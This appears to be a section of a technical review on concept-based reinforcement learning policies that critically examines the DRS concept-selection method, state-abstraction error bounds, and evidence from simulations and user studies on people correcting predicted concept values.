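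Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, try to attach meanings to concepts after training. Their agents play StarCraft battles and a foraging game in teams, and each agent acts on 8, 16 or 24 learned concepts. The training loss includes the usual error in action values and the errors in reconstructing the agent's observation and the overall state from the concepts. After training, they match each part of the observation to the concept that most affects its reconstruction. In one run, the ninth concept corresponded to a particular enemy unit.

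On one very hard StarCraft map, these agents won over 90% of battles and beat QMIX, a standard method for training teams. Their performance there dropped sharply when they had only eight concepts. The comparison with QMIX doesn't isolate the effect of concepts, because each agent also uses a summary of its teammates' concepts and earns extra reward for exploring. The concepts may also merge few states, because each one is a list of numbers rather than a yes-or-no value, and the reconstruction penalty encourages the agent to preserve details of its observation.

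Some methods use concepts without merging any states. In *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model picks out the objects that a robot's task description mentions. The policy learns to reconstruct these concepts, and a reward based on the reconstruction's accuracy guides exploration. The robot succeeded in 80% of trials on a real-world manipulation task. Because its policy doesn't act on the concepts directly, bounds on the value lost by merging states don't apply to it.

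### How much these policies merge

The experiments show that good concept-based policies exist in several games and that standard methods can find them, but they provide less evidence about how coarse an abstraction can be. In DoorKey, the concepts give the positions of the agent, the key and the door, the agent's direction, and whether the door is open. These cover nearly everything that can differ between two states, so ε should be close to zero whatever the task's rewards are. In Boxing, the concepts are the coordinates of both fighters in two successive frames, which allow more than 10¹⁸ combinations. A policy that uses such concepts is easier to inspect than one that uses pixels, but these experiments hardly test what happens when an agent has to treat different situations alike.

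Leakage can reduce the merging further. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) proposes limiting it with a training penalty that removes information unrelated to the concept. When LICORICE's concepts are discrete, the policy receives only the most probable value of each, so no information leaks through graded scores. This protection does not apply in CartPole, where the concepts are continuous.

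None of these studies of concept-based policies measures ε or compares the observed loss with a bound, although Raman and colleagues later used an estimate of ε to select concepts. The Go clusters would be a convenient place to start, because there are only 64 of them and the DQN agent already estimates the action values. One could use recorded games to compute the largest Q-distance within each cluster. The bound would probably remain uninformative, because at the γ of 0.99 used by Delfosse and colleagues, ε would have to be below 0.005. A more useful experiment would compare several sets of concepts on the same task and check whether policies based on sets with a smaller ε earn more reward.

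## Simulated experiments on concept selection

Raman and colleagues ran part of such an experiment. They compared policies trained on different sets of concepts from the same bank, but did not report ε for any set. Their results can therefore show whether DRS chooses useful concepts, but not whether it does so because ε is small.

### Five tasks and three simpler rules

The five tasks are CartPole, MiniGrid, the Atari games Pong and Boxing, and Glucose, a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. In Glucose, the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes, and the reward penalises blood sugar that is too high or too low. Each selection method chose a quarter of the concept bank (k = K/4). PPO then trained policies on the chosen concepts, using six random seeds.

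| Task | What the concepts describe | K | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | position and velocity of the cart, angle and angular velocity of the pole | 12 | 3 |
| MiniGrid | agent's position and direction, key, door, nearby obstacles | 44 | 11 |
| Pong | positions, velocities and offsets of the ball and paddles | 228 | 57 |
| Boxing | positions, velocities and offsets of the two fighters | not stated | K/4 |
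| Glucose | blood sugar and its trend, carbohydrates, insulin, recent doses | about 40 | 10 |

The figure for Glucose follows from the values of k in the paper. All the concepts are yes-or-no questions about measurements. In CartPole, for instance, the position and the angle have two thresholds each, and the two velocities have four each.

The experiments compared DRS with three simpler rules. The random rule picks any k concepts. The variance rule favours concepts with high variance. A concept that is true in a share p of states has variance p(1 − p), which is highest when the concept divides the states evenly. The greedy rule picks the concepts for which action values vary least among the states where the concept is true and among those where it is false.

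The paper's appendix describes the variance and greedy rules as scoring each concept separately, so they can choose two concepts that carry the same information. This is likely in MiniGrid, whose concept bank has two concepts for each yes-or-no feature, such as whether the door is open. If one concept means "open" and the other "closed", each rule gives the two concepts the same score. The second adds nothing under DRS, because it separates no new pairs of states. Part of DRS's advantage may therefore come from avoiding duplicates rather than from using Q-distance. A greedy search on DRS's objective would also avoid duplicates, but it was not among the baselines.

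### Results with true and predicted concepts

When the policies received the true concept values, DRS beat all three baselines in four of the five tasks but did poorly in Pong. Raman and colleagues converted rewards to a scale from 0 to 100 and reported the gain over the best baseline as a percentage.

| Task | Gain over the best baseline | Highest score the baseline can have had |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% | 39 |
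| MiniGrid | 28% | 78 |
| Boxing | 5% | 95 |
| Glucose | 44% | 69 |

The last column is calculated from the gain and the maximum possible score of 100. A gain of 159% means that DRS scored 2.59 times as much as the best baseline, so the baseline scored at most 100/2.59, or about 39. In CartPole, that is at most 193 steps of balancing out of a possible 500. The percentage doesn't determine DRS's own score, since scores of 25.9 against 10 and 100 against 38.6 give the same gain. It also doesn't measure value loss.

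The percentages also depend on where the scale starts. For Glucose, the researchers set the range from −20 to 40 after seeing how all the policies performed. On this scale, rewards of 10 and 23.2 become scores of 50 and 72, a gain of 44%. If the range had started at −100, the same rewards would become scores of 79 and 88, a gain of 12%. A larger percentage gain in one task than in another therefore doesn't mean that concept selection mattered more in that task.

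The size of the gain in Glucose is uncertain for another reason. In a second experiment, which varied the number of concepts, DRS was 131% better than the alternatives at k = 10. The main results give 44% for what appears to be the same setting, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With fewer concepts, the advantage grew in MiniGrid, to 96% at k = 7, but shrank in CartPole, to 32% at k = 2. In Boxing, DRS overtook the baselines only when it could choose enough concepts. CartPole, which has the largest gain, is a noisy task, and Raman and colleagues warn that small differences in the concepts or training can change its results greatly.

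The next experiment replaced the true values with the outputs of neural networks trained on 50,000 steps of play. DRS and its variant DRS-log, which allows for prediction errors, both did at least 58% better than the alternatives in CartPole, and the paper describes both as optimal in MiniGrid, Pong and Boxing. The predictors made no errors in Glucose, so there was nothing further to test there.

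Leakage could explain the reversal in Pong, and another experiment in the paper fits this explanation. When the researchers varied the accuracy of the predictors, 95% accuracy was not enough for a near-optimal reward in Pong. Yet DRS did as well as possible with the trained networks, which were at least 95% accurate on each concept. If the accuracy experiment used yes-or-no values, the trained networks' graded scores could account for the difference. The results with true concept values are therefore a cleaner test of selection.

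### More concepts or better predictions

In MiniGrid, policies with more concepts reached a higher reward by the end of training, and policies with more accurate predictors needed fewer training steps to get there. The theory predicts the first result, but its limits on value loss don't cover the second, because they concern how good a policy is rather than how long it takes to learn.

In CartPole, accuracy also limited the final reward. The score never exceeded 38 with two concepts, and never exceeded 43 with predictors that were 85% accurate. With three concepts at 95% accuracy, it reached 77, or 385 of the 500 steps.

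If errors are independent, three concepts at 85% accuracy are all correct in 61% of steps, compared with 86% of steps at 95% accuracy. But the share of steps with an error doesn't by itself determine the loss. In MiniGrid, policies using 95% accurate predictors scored 93, although eleven concepts at that accuracy would all be correct in only 57% of steps. An agent in a grid can usually undo a wrong turn, whereas a few wrong pushes can topple a pole. The bound on average loss accounts for this difference by including the loss from a wrong action.

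### The concepts chosen in MiniGrid

The eleven concepts that DRS chose in MiniGrid were spread over most of the features in the bank.

| Feature | Chosen | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction | 3 | 4 |
| Agent's position | 3 | 10 |
| Obstacles next to the agent | 2 | 8 |
| Key's position | 1 | 5 + 5 |
| Door's position | 1 | 5 + 5 |
| Whether the door is open | 1 | 2 |

The variance and greedy rules chose no concepts about direction. The agent moves by turning or stepping forward, so two states that differ only in direction can need different actions. For example, an agent just to the left of an open door should step forward if it faces right and turn otherwise. Three concepts are enough to identify all four directions, since an agent that faces none of the three must face the fourth.

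The variance rule can miss the agent's direction. If the agent faces each way equally often, each direction concept is true in a quarter of states and has a variance of 0.19. The door and the four possible obstacles make up ten concepts in the bank. If each of these is true in more than a quarter but less than three quarters of states, all ten rank above direction and leave one place for all the other concepts. How often a concept is true can be a poor guide to its importance, as Pravetz also found with clusters in Go.

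These policies merge many more states than the policies in most earlier experiments. The positions of the agent, key and door, the agent's direction and the door's state allow up to 125,000 combinations, while the eleven chosen concepts allow at most 768. When a policy is given true concept values, it has no graded scores from which to recover the missing detail, so a high reward in this setting is evidence that a coarse abstraction can preserve good behaviour.

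### Changing the settings of DRS

Raman and colleagues tested their main design choices in CartPole and MiniGrid. Restoring the ordering constraint lowered the reward in CartPole with true concept values. So did setting ρ, the required share of separated pairs with different best actions, to 0 or 0.99 instead of 0.75. They reported their main results on the same two tasks, which gives DRS a small advantage over baselines that had no setting to tune.

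The structure of CartPole may explain why ρ = 0 does badly. A pole that leans slightly left and one that leans equally far right need opposite pushes, but a skilled agent can recover from both, so their action values are nearly equal. A pole that is about to fall has much lower values. Without the constraint on best actions, the program may use its few concepts to separate safe states from hopeless ones, as it did with the concept "rich" in the one-step example. At ρ = 0.99, the constraint requires separating nearly every pair of states with different best actions, including pairs where the choice hardly matters.

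The result for the ordering constraint fits the theory poorly. With the constraint, DRS finds the set with the smallest ε in its sample, but the version without it did better in CartPole with an ε at least as large. This is the paper's only evidence on how ε relates to reward, and a single noisy task is not enough to establish the relationship.

The experiments also don't test the limit on value loss, because the paper doesn't report the limit's value for any policy. In CartPole the limit would be uninformative. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, it is informative only if ε is below 0.005. Three concepts give at most eight cells, but states from which the pole must fall within one, two, and so on up to nine steps have nine values that differ from one another by more than 0.005. At least one cell would therefore contain two of these values, which would make ε greater than 0.005.

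CartPole would nevertheless be a good environment for testing the selection rule. Training six times with each of the 220 possible sets of three concepts would take 1,320 runs. The results would show how close DRS comes to the best set and whether sets with a smaller ε achieve higher returns.

DRS doesn't need a good reference policy. In MiniGrid, DRS and DRS-log performed optimally even when the reference policy had trained for only 100,000 steps. The variance and greedy rules did at least 18% worse however long the reference policy trained. The DRS results are better than the theory guarantees, because the bound for estimated action values depends on their largest error, which can be large after so little training. Cobo and colleagues had similarly found useful features from human players who often lost. The MiniGrid test covers only one task, however, and a weak policy in a harder game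 might never reach the states that matter.

Every selection method ran in under ten minutes, and computing the action values took less than ten more, whereas training can take hours. Doubling the bank in Pong to more than 400 concepts increased the running time by only 23%, but the added concepts were redundant, so they created no new strings of concept values. Concepts that doubled the number of strings would roughly quadruple the number of pairs, and the program could become much slower.

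### Bird photographs

The comparison with manual selection uses image classification instead of reinforcement learning. The CUB dataset contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. Most researchers use a subset of 112, which Raman and colleagues describe as manually selected. Starting from all 312 with k = 112, DRS, DRS-log and the variance rule each selected that same subset. With 80 concepts, their accuracy was within 0.6% of the accuracy with all 112.

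The 112 concepts are less of a human choice than this suggests. Koh and colleagues gave every species the majority label for each concept, then kept the concepts true of at least 10 of the 200 species. Among concepts true of fewer than half the species, variance rises with frequency, so the variance rule is almost certain to recover the list.

For DRS, the exact match is harder to interpret. In this version, any two photographs of different species have a distance of 1, so a concept that is true of m species separates m(200 − m) pairs of species. This number is proportional to the concept's variance, so the two rules rank single concepts in the same order. But DRS counts each pair only once, however many concepts separate it. With the majority labels, the 112 concepts separate every pair because they give each species its own string. Any other set that does this would score the same, and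 in principle eight concepts could be enough. If DRS used these labels, the match may therefore depend on how the solver broke ties.

Accuracy on this dataset is also a doubtful measure of concepts. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the majority labels agree with the labels of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A classifier given the true labels of each photograph identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas the models of Koh and colleagues identified 76% to 80% from predicted concepts. Much of the difference seems to come from other clues to the species in the concept scores. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted the predictors to small patches of the image, the accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. They advise against reading much into small differences in accuracy, so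 the 0.6% is weak evidence that the other 32 concepts are unnecessary.

Simple rules also do well on this kind of data in other studies. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks concepts by their average positive activation, which is how strongly they respond when present. This ranking beat random selection by 27.7 percentage points with 50 of 370 bird concepts, and by 23.8 points with 100. The reinforcement learning tasks are a harder test for simple rules because a concept's importance in those tasks depends on what happens later.

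### Other ways to choose concepts

No independent group appears to have replicated the DRS results, and none of the main alternatives has been tested against DRS on the same tasks. Unlike DRS, most of these alternatives do not require action values.

A language model can be used to select concepts. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a description of a robot's task, such as fetching something that can hold water, and used it to select the relevant items from 29 kinds of object and 81 colours or textures. They then trained a policy to imitate demonstrations, with only the relevant objects in its input. It performed about as well as a policy with features chosen by people, and the selection took much less human time. Selecting concepts this way requires no trained policy, but it relies on the task description alone and gives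 no limit on the value lost.

In *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the concepts and a decision tree selects among them. A vision-language model labels the training images, and the tree learns to predict which skill an expert would use next. Concepts that the tree never tests do not affect the decision. On four real-robot tasks, including making coffee and heating bread, this method had the highest overall completion rate of those compared. Because the tree learns to imitate an expert's choices, its training objective is best-action agreement, as in the work of Cobo and colleagues. But the concept predictor also trains on the expert's choices, which encourages leakage.

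*Sequential knockoffs* are a statistical alternative. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable that keeps its correlations with the other variables but has no link of its own to the outcome, so a real variable is worth keeping only if it predicts the outcome better than its copy. *Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this idea in a method that, with enough data, finds the smallest set of state variables that keeps the process Markov and preserves the rewards. This requirement is close to model agreement, so the method may keep a variable that affects the reward but never the best action, which may be too strict for a designer who wants a short list of concepts.

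The number of concepts can also vary between inputs. After selecting its concepts, the image classifier of Stammer and colleagues is trained to predict from the first few alone, and it uses more only when its prediction is uncertain. DRS gives the policy the same k concepts in every state, even where one would be enough to determine the action.

Experts can also remove concepts by hand, as Delfosse and colleagues did with the opponent's paddle in Pong. This takes work, but experts can use knowledge that isn't in recorded play. From recorded play alone, DRS would have little basis for selecting the ball over the paddle, because the paddle follows the ball closely.

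## Human correction of concepts: the theorem, the simulations and the studies with people

A person can also correct predicted concept values while the policy runs, and the policy then takes the action it has learned for the corrected values. The correction assigns the state to a different cell for that step without changing the state itself. At the next step, the predictor generates new values.

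How much a single correction helps therefore depends on the state the agent reaches next. On the ring of four states with the concept "even", an agent whose predictor misclassifies state 2 as odd stays there forever. If a person corrects the prediction to "even" once, the agent moves to state 3, which the predictor classifies correctly, and the value of state 2 rises from 0 to 9. Suppose instead that the predictor misclassifies state 1 as even. A correction keeps the agent in state 1, where the predictor makes the same error at the next step. One correction raises the value only from 9.1 to 9.19, and the person has to repeat it at every step to reach the optimal 10.

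Corrections cannot add a distinction that the concepts lack. With the concept "divisible by 3", the agent leaves state 1 when it should stay, even though every concept value it receives is true. A person could make it stay by entering "yes" for state 1, but that value would be false, and the person would already need to know the right action. Once a person has corrected every selected concept, the policy receives the true string g(s) and takes one action per cell of g, so its value can't exceed that of the best policy on those cells. Corrections remove the predictor's errors but don't change the abstraction error ε(g). A correction also doesn't help if the policy takes the same action in the predicted cell as in the true one.

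Correcting only some of the concepts can do harm, even if every corrected value is right. In the task where the agent should go left when two concepts have the same value and right when they differ, suppose both concepts are true but the predictor outputs "no" for both. The agent still goes left, because the two errors cancel out. If a person corrects only one of them, the values differ and the agent wrongly goes right.

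### The intervention theorem

Raman and colleagues prove a theorem about concept selection and correction. Let V(c, δ) be the expected return of the best policy on a concept set c when δ lists the accuracy of each concept. A person corrects a share α of the concepts, which raises their accuracies towards 1, and δ(α) lists the accuracies afterwards. The theorem concerns two concept sets c and c′ with ε(c) ≤ ε(c′). Its conclusion is that, for every α from 0 to 1,

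V(c, δ(α)) ≥ V(c′, δ(α)).

It rests on two assumptions:

- Persistence: if V(c, δ) ≥ V(c′, δ), the same order holds at all lower accuracies.
- Ranking by ε: if ε(c) ≤ ε(c′), then c has at least as high a value as c′ when every concept is perfectly accurate.

Ranking by ε ensures that c does at least as well as c′ at perfect accuracy. The accuracies δ(α) are no higher than perfect, so by persistence the same order holds there. The proof works for any accuracies, including those at α = 0, where nobody corrects anything, so it does not depend on human correction.

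The theorem also ranks concept sets by their return after correction, not by how much they gain from it. Suppose correction raises the return of c from 80 to 85 and that of c′ from 40 to 84. This is consistent with the theorem, but c′ gains almost nine times as much. Raman and colleagues nevertheless interpret the result as meaning that policies with more decision-relevant concepts benefit more from the same human effort. They also note that persistence holds if the return is the sum of one term that depends only on the concept set and another that depends only on accuracy. In that case, contrary to their interpretation, every concept set gains the same amount from a given improvement in accuracy.

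Their other condition for persistence, that errors are independent across concepts, is not enough. In the earlier task with two concepts to compare, if the right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, the pair of concepts has ε = 0 and a return of 1 with perfect predictors. A rival set, with one concept that indicates the right action in 90% of states and another that is always false, has a return of 0.9. If each concept is instead predicted with 80% accuracy and independent errors, the pair leads to the right action only when both predictions are right or both are wrong, so its return is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The rival set's return is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If a person then corrects one of the two concepts at random, the average return is 0.80 for the pair and 0.82 for the rival set, so the set with the larger ε still has the higher return.

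Ranking concepts by ε fails in the one-step task with rewards (10, 9), (9, 10), (1, 0) and (0, 1). "Rich" has the smaller ε but a mean return of 5, against 5.5 for "left is best". At 85% accuracy, "left is best" has a mean return of 5.35, and correcting it raises this to 5.5. "Rich" has a mean return of 5 at any accuracy, because neither action is better on average in either of its cells, so correcting it has no effect on the return. Correction therefore widens the gap between the two concepts from 0.35 to 0.5.

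Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem is limited in two ways. First, it compares the two concept sets at the same accuracies, but one set's concepts may be harder to predict than the other's, as velocities are in CartPole. Second, V(c, δ) refers to the best policy for the accuracies δ, but a deployed policy was trained on uncorrected predictions and does not change when a person starts to correct them.

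### Simulated corrections with DRS

Raman and colleagues tested correction in four of their five tasks, leaving out Glucose, where the predictors made no errors. A program chose half of the selected concepts at random and made them perfectly accurate. To create more need for correction, the researchers trained the predictors for a single pass over the data and cut policy training short, except in CartPole. After correction, DRS outperformed every alternative by 40% in CartPole, 87% in MiniGrid, 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing.

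These figures compare final rewards, so they include any lead that DRS had before correction. The paper states how much correction itself added only for CartPole. The reward of the DRS policy rose by 7% at α = 0.5 and by 30% at α = 0.75, where its lead was 73%. CartPole uses only three concepts, so a share of 0.5 must mean one or two concepts.

CartPole is a noisy task, and its results are too uneven to show whether DRS gains more from correction than other methods do. If the DRS score without correction is set to 100, it rises to 107 with half the concepts corrected (α = 0.5) and to 130 at α = 0.75. DRS leads by 40% and 73% at those two levels, which puts the best baseline at about 76 and 75. In the main experiment with learned predictors, DRS was at least 58% ahead without any correction, which would put the best baseline at 63 or less. If the two experiments are comparable, correcting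 half the concepts added at least 13 points to the baseline and 7 to DRS. Between α = 0.5 and α = 0.75, DRS gained 23 points and the baseline none.

DRS-log did worse than DRS in some of these tests. It selects concepts partly for their accuracy, which is no longer an advantage once a person makes the chosen concept perfectly accurate. In the earlier example, DRS-log rejected the concept that separates the more distant pair of states because it was only 85% accurate, but that concept would have been the better choice if a person corrected whichever one was picked. A designer who expects corrections therefore has less reason to avoid concepts that the predictor often gets wrong but people find easy.

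### Perfect corrections in classification and on robots

Most other evidence on correction also comes from an oracle, a program that supplies the true concept values. Koh and colleagues used one in 2020. On knee x-rays graded from 0 to 3, correcting two of ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. On bird photographs, the gain was large only after the oracle corrected several groups of concepts, partly because it corrected them in random order.

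The effect of corrections depended on the training method. When all ten x-ray concepts were corrected, the grader f trained on true concept values had the lowest error. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the graders trained on predicted values. Where training put too little weight on concept accuracy, corrections slightly increased the error. The policies of Raman and colleagues learn from predicted values, so corrections may help them less than they could.

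Graded scores are also harder to correct, because "yes" does not correspond to any particular score. When correcting a bird concept to "yes", Koh and colleagues set its score to the 95th percentile of its training scores, and for "no" they used the 5th. Replacing the original score also erases any leakage it carried, so a true correction can remove information that the model was using.

Correcting concepts produced the most striking gain for a learned policy in a robot game of tag, where Zabounidis and colleagues had an oracle correct every wrong concept at every time step. In simulation, the defenders' win rate hardly changed with two robots per team, but rose from 0.74 to 0.80 with three and from 0.78 to 0.86 with five. On real robots, where the predictor was often wrong, the win rate rose from 0.25 to 0.95. The researchers also tested correcting only some of the concepts in the two-robot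 game.

| Concepts corrected | Win rate, simulation | Win rate, real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Range, strategy, target | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Orientation, distance | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All except strategy | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.84 | 0.95 |

On the real robots, correcting range and target in addition to orientation and distance lowered the win rate from 0.80 to 0.60. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this partly to the strategy concept, whose predictions got worse when the other concepts were corrected. In a sequential task, a correction changes which states the agent visits next, and the predictor may be less reliable in those states. Each win rate for the real robots comes from only 20 games, so the drop is four games.

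The policy with extra unlabelled inputs benefited from correction only in simulation, where its win rate rose by 0.02 to 0.08. On the real robots, it won 10% of games without corrections and none with them. People could not correct orientation and distance, which mattered most, because they were not among the policy's labelled concepts.

### Which concept to correct first

An expert's time is expensive, so the order of corrections matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several rules for choosing that order on the bird photographs. The oracle needed 43 corrections per image to halve the error when it corrected concepts in random order, but only 12 when it started with the concepts whose predicted probability was closest to one half. Sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images, so that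 difficult images received more, worked better still.

Shin and colleagues also measured what happens when necessary concepts are missing. In artificial data with every relevant concept available, correction brought the error to zero. With half of the concepts hidden, about 13% of predictions remained wrong after correcting every available concept. On images of skin disease, about 29% remained wrong. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning when states share a cell but need different actions.

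In reinforcement learning, uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which concepts to correct. A concept may be uncertain in a state where the policy would take the same action whatever the concept's value, while a confident error may send the agent to a state it cannot return from. A better rule would multiply the chance that a concept is wrong by the value lost if the agent acts on the error. Action values like those DRS already uses could provide an estimate of that loss.

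Designers can also train a model to make good use of corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, simulate them during training. For each example, the training procedure corrects T further concepts and minimises

(error before + w^T × error after)/(1 + w^T),

along with terms for concept accuracy and for learning which concept to ask about next. With w = 1.1, an error after six corrections counts 1.77 times as much as an error before them. On photographs of birds and celebrities, correcting a random quarter of the concepts then improved accuracy by about 10%. Without corrections, the models were about as accurate as comparable ones. The drawback is that such a model also follows wrong corrections more readily, as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge.

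Correcting a concept also involves choosing what value to enter. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares setting the concept to exactly 0 or 1 with keeping it in the range that the model's predictions make plausible. Exact values usually gave the best or nearly the best final predictions, while plausible values often gave more accurate concepts. Simulated corrections are still common in this research. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for instance, even the corrections labelled "manual" come from a program that looks up the true concepts.

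### What happened when people took part

Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, studied how concept-based explanations affect people's play in two sequential tasks, the board game Connect 4 and Lunar Lander, where the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it. Participants played three scored games, watched a well-trained agent with or without explanations, and then played three more. A typical Connect 4 explanation was that the agent plays column 4 because this gives it control of the centre and makes three in a row.

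The Connect 4 study had 75 participants in five groups. Those who saw such explanations improved significantly more than those who saw no explanation, only the action, or the action with its estimated value. In the Lunar Lander study, with 105 participants in seven groups, the basic explanations repeated the same concepts at nearly every step and didn't help. Participants improved significantly only with a version that kept the most urgent concepts and grouped repeated steps together.

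The study shows that people can learn to play better from concepts, but it did not test correction. Participants could not change any concept, and the concepts described the agent's moves without determining them. Each group had only 15 people. Players were scored by their average reward per move, using the reward function that trained the agent, which in Connect 4 gave points for the same concepts that the explanations named. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect players making the kinds of moves they had just read about, whether or not they won more games.

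In one study from *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model. The model read the cards, predicted concepts such as the player's total, and recommended a move. It had learned its moves from a strategy guide instead of by trial and error, but the task is otherwise close to a small reinforcement learning problem. Half of the participants could change the concept values, and 23 of these 52 did.

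Seeing the concepts significantly improved the players' choice of moves, but changing them did not. Changing them may have helped with the less accurate of two models. Among players who could change that model's concepts and had no other aid, those who made changes chose the best move, according to the strategy guide, 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. With the more accurate model, those who made changes chose the best move 84% of the time, compared with 87% for the rest. These groups are small, and the players chose whether to make changes.

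The same researchers asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to diagnose skin conditions from ten images each. Seven of them made 93 changes to the concepts, 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. The changes generally made the concept values more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model relied on different concepts than the clinicians did. A simulation in which an oracle corrects every concept would not reveal this problem, because it involves no choice about which concepts are worth correcting.

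They also describe an earlier recommender system for documents in which editing concepts improved the accuracy of recommendations by 20% to 47%. The concepts in that system described the users' own interests, so the users were the best judges of the right values.

The largest study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), had 705 participants, of whom 363 classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent and 342 classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Its predictions used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. The table gives participants' accuracy with different kinds of support.

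| Support from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

People who could change the concepts were at most one percentage point more accurate than people who could only see them. About a third of those who could make changes never did. With sparrows, those who did were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the label. They were right on 88% of the items where they changed a concept and 79% of the others. People who make changes may simply be more careful, although Bogani and colleagues found no such advantage with emails. They suggest that correction helps most when the task is unfamiliar and the concepts are easy to see. In both studies, people who had changed concepts rated the model lower on one question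 about trust, perhaps because they had noticed its mistakes.

### What simulated users leave out

Real people sometimes correct values that were already right. In the email study, participants changed 22% of the concept values that disagreed with the dataset's labels and 9% of those that agreed. With sparrows, the figures were 33% and 5%. Let h be the share of wrong values that people change, w the share of right values that they change, and δ the concept accuracy before they start. Their changes reduce the number of errors only if

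(1 − δ)h > δw.

This requires a concept accuracy below about 87% at the rates for sparrows and below about 71% at the rates for emails. If people behaved the same way with a 95% accurate predictor, they would lower its accuracy to about 92% or 88%. They might leave more values alone if most were right, and some of the changes people made were probably experiments to see how the prediction would change. In Furby and colleagues' Blackjack study, 160 of the 243 changes looked more like exploration than correction. But a policy controlling a robot acts on an experimental value as it would on any other.

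Wrong concept values can make an agent perform much worse. Sun and colleagues forced single learned concepts to a fixed value throughout a StarCraft battle. Without interference, their agents won all ten test battles. With one of three concepts forced off, they won at most one in ten, and with it forced on, they won between three and seven. An occasional mistake by a person would do less damage than a value that is wrong for much of the battle, but the test shows how strongly a policy can depend on one concept.

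People may also give a concept a different meaning from the one the predictor was trained on. In MiniGrid, four concepts indicate whether an obstacle is to the right of, to the left of, above or below the agent on the map. A person who takes "right" to mean the agent's own right will enter wrong values whenever the agent isn't facing up, and will be sure that they are correct. Missing information causes similar problems. Shin and colleagues found that a common way of simulating corrections sets a concept to "no" if the relevant part of the bird isn't visible in the image. This multiplied the error by more than seven on images whose concepts the model had predicted perfectly.

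A simulated correction also arrives instantly. In classification, delay doesn't make a correction less accurate, but an agent keeps acting while the person decides. In the ring example where the agent is stuck in state 2, an immediate correction is worth 9, but one that comes five steps late is worth 0.9⁵ × 9, or about 5.3. The stuck agent can still be corrected after a delay, whereas in pole balancing the pole may already have fallen. The workload matters too. Correcting half of the 57 concepts in Pong means setting about 28 values at every step, while many of Bogani and colleagues' participants changed nothing when they had six concepts and no time limit.

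The theorem and the simulations are about a person correcting a learned policy's concepts while it acts, but none of the studies with people covers this case. MiniGrid would suit such a study because the game can wait for the player. Participants could correct some policies whose concepts were chosen by DRS and others whose concepts were chosen by a simpler rule. Recording each policy's reward before and after correction would measure the gain directly.
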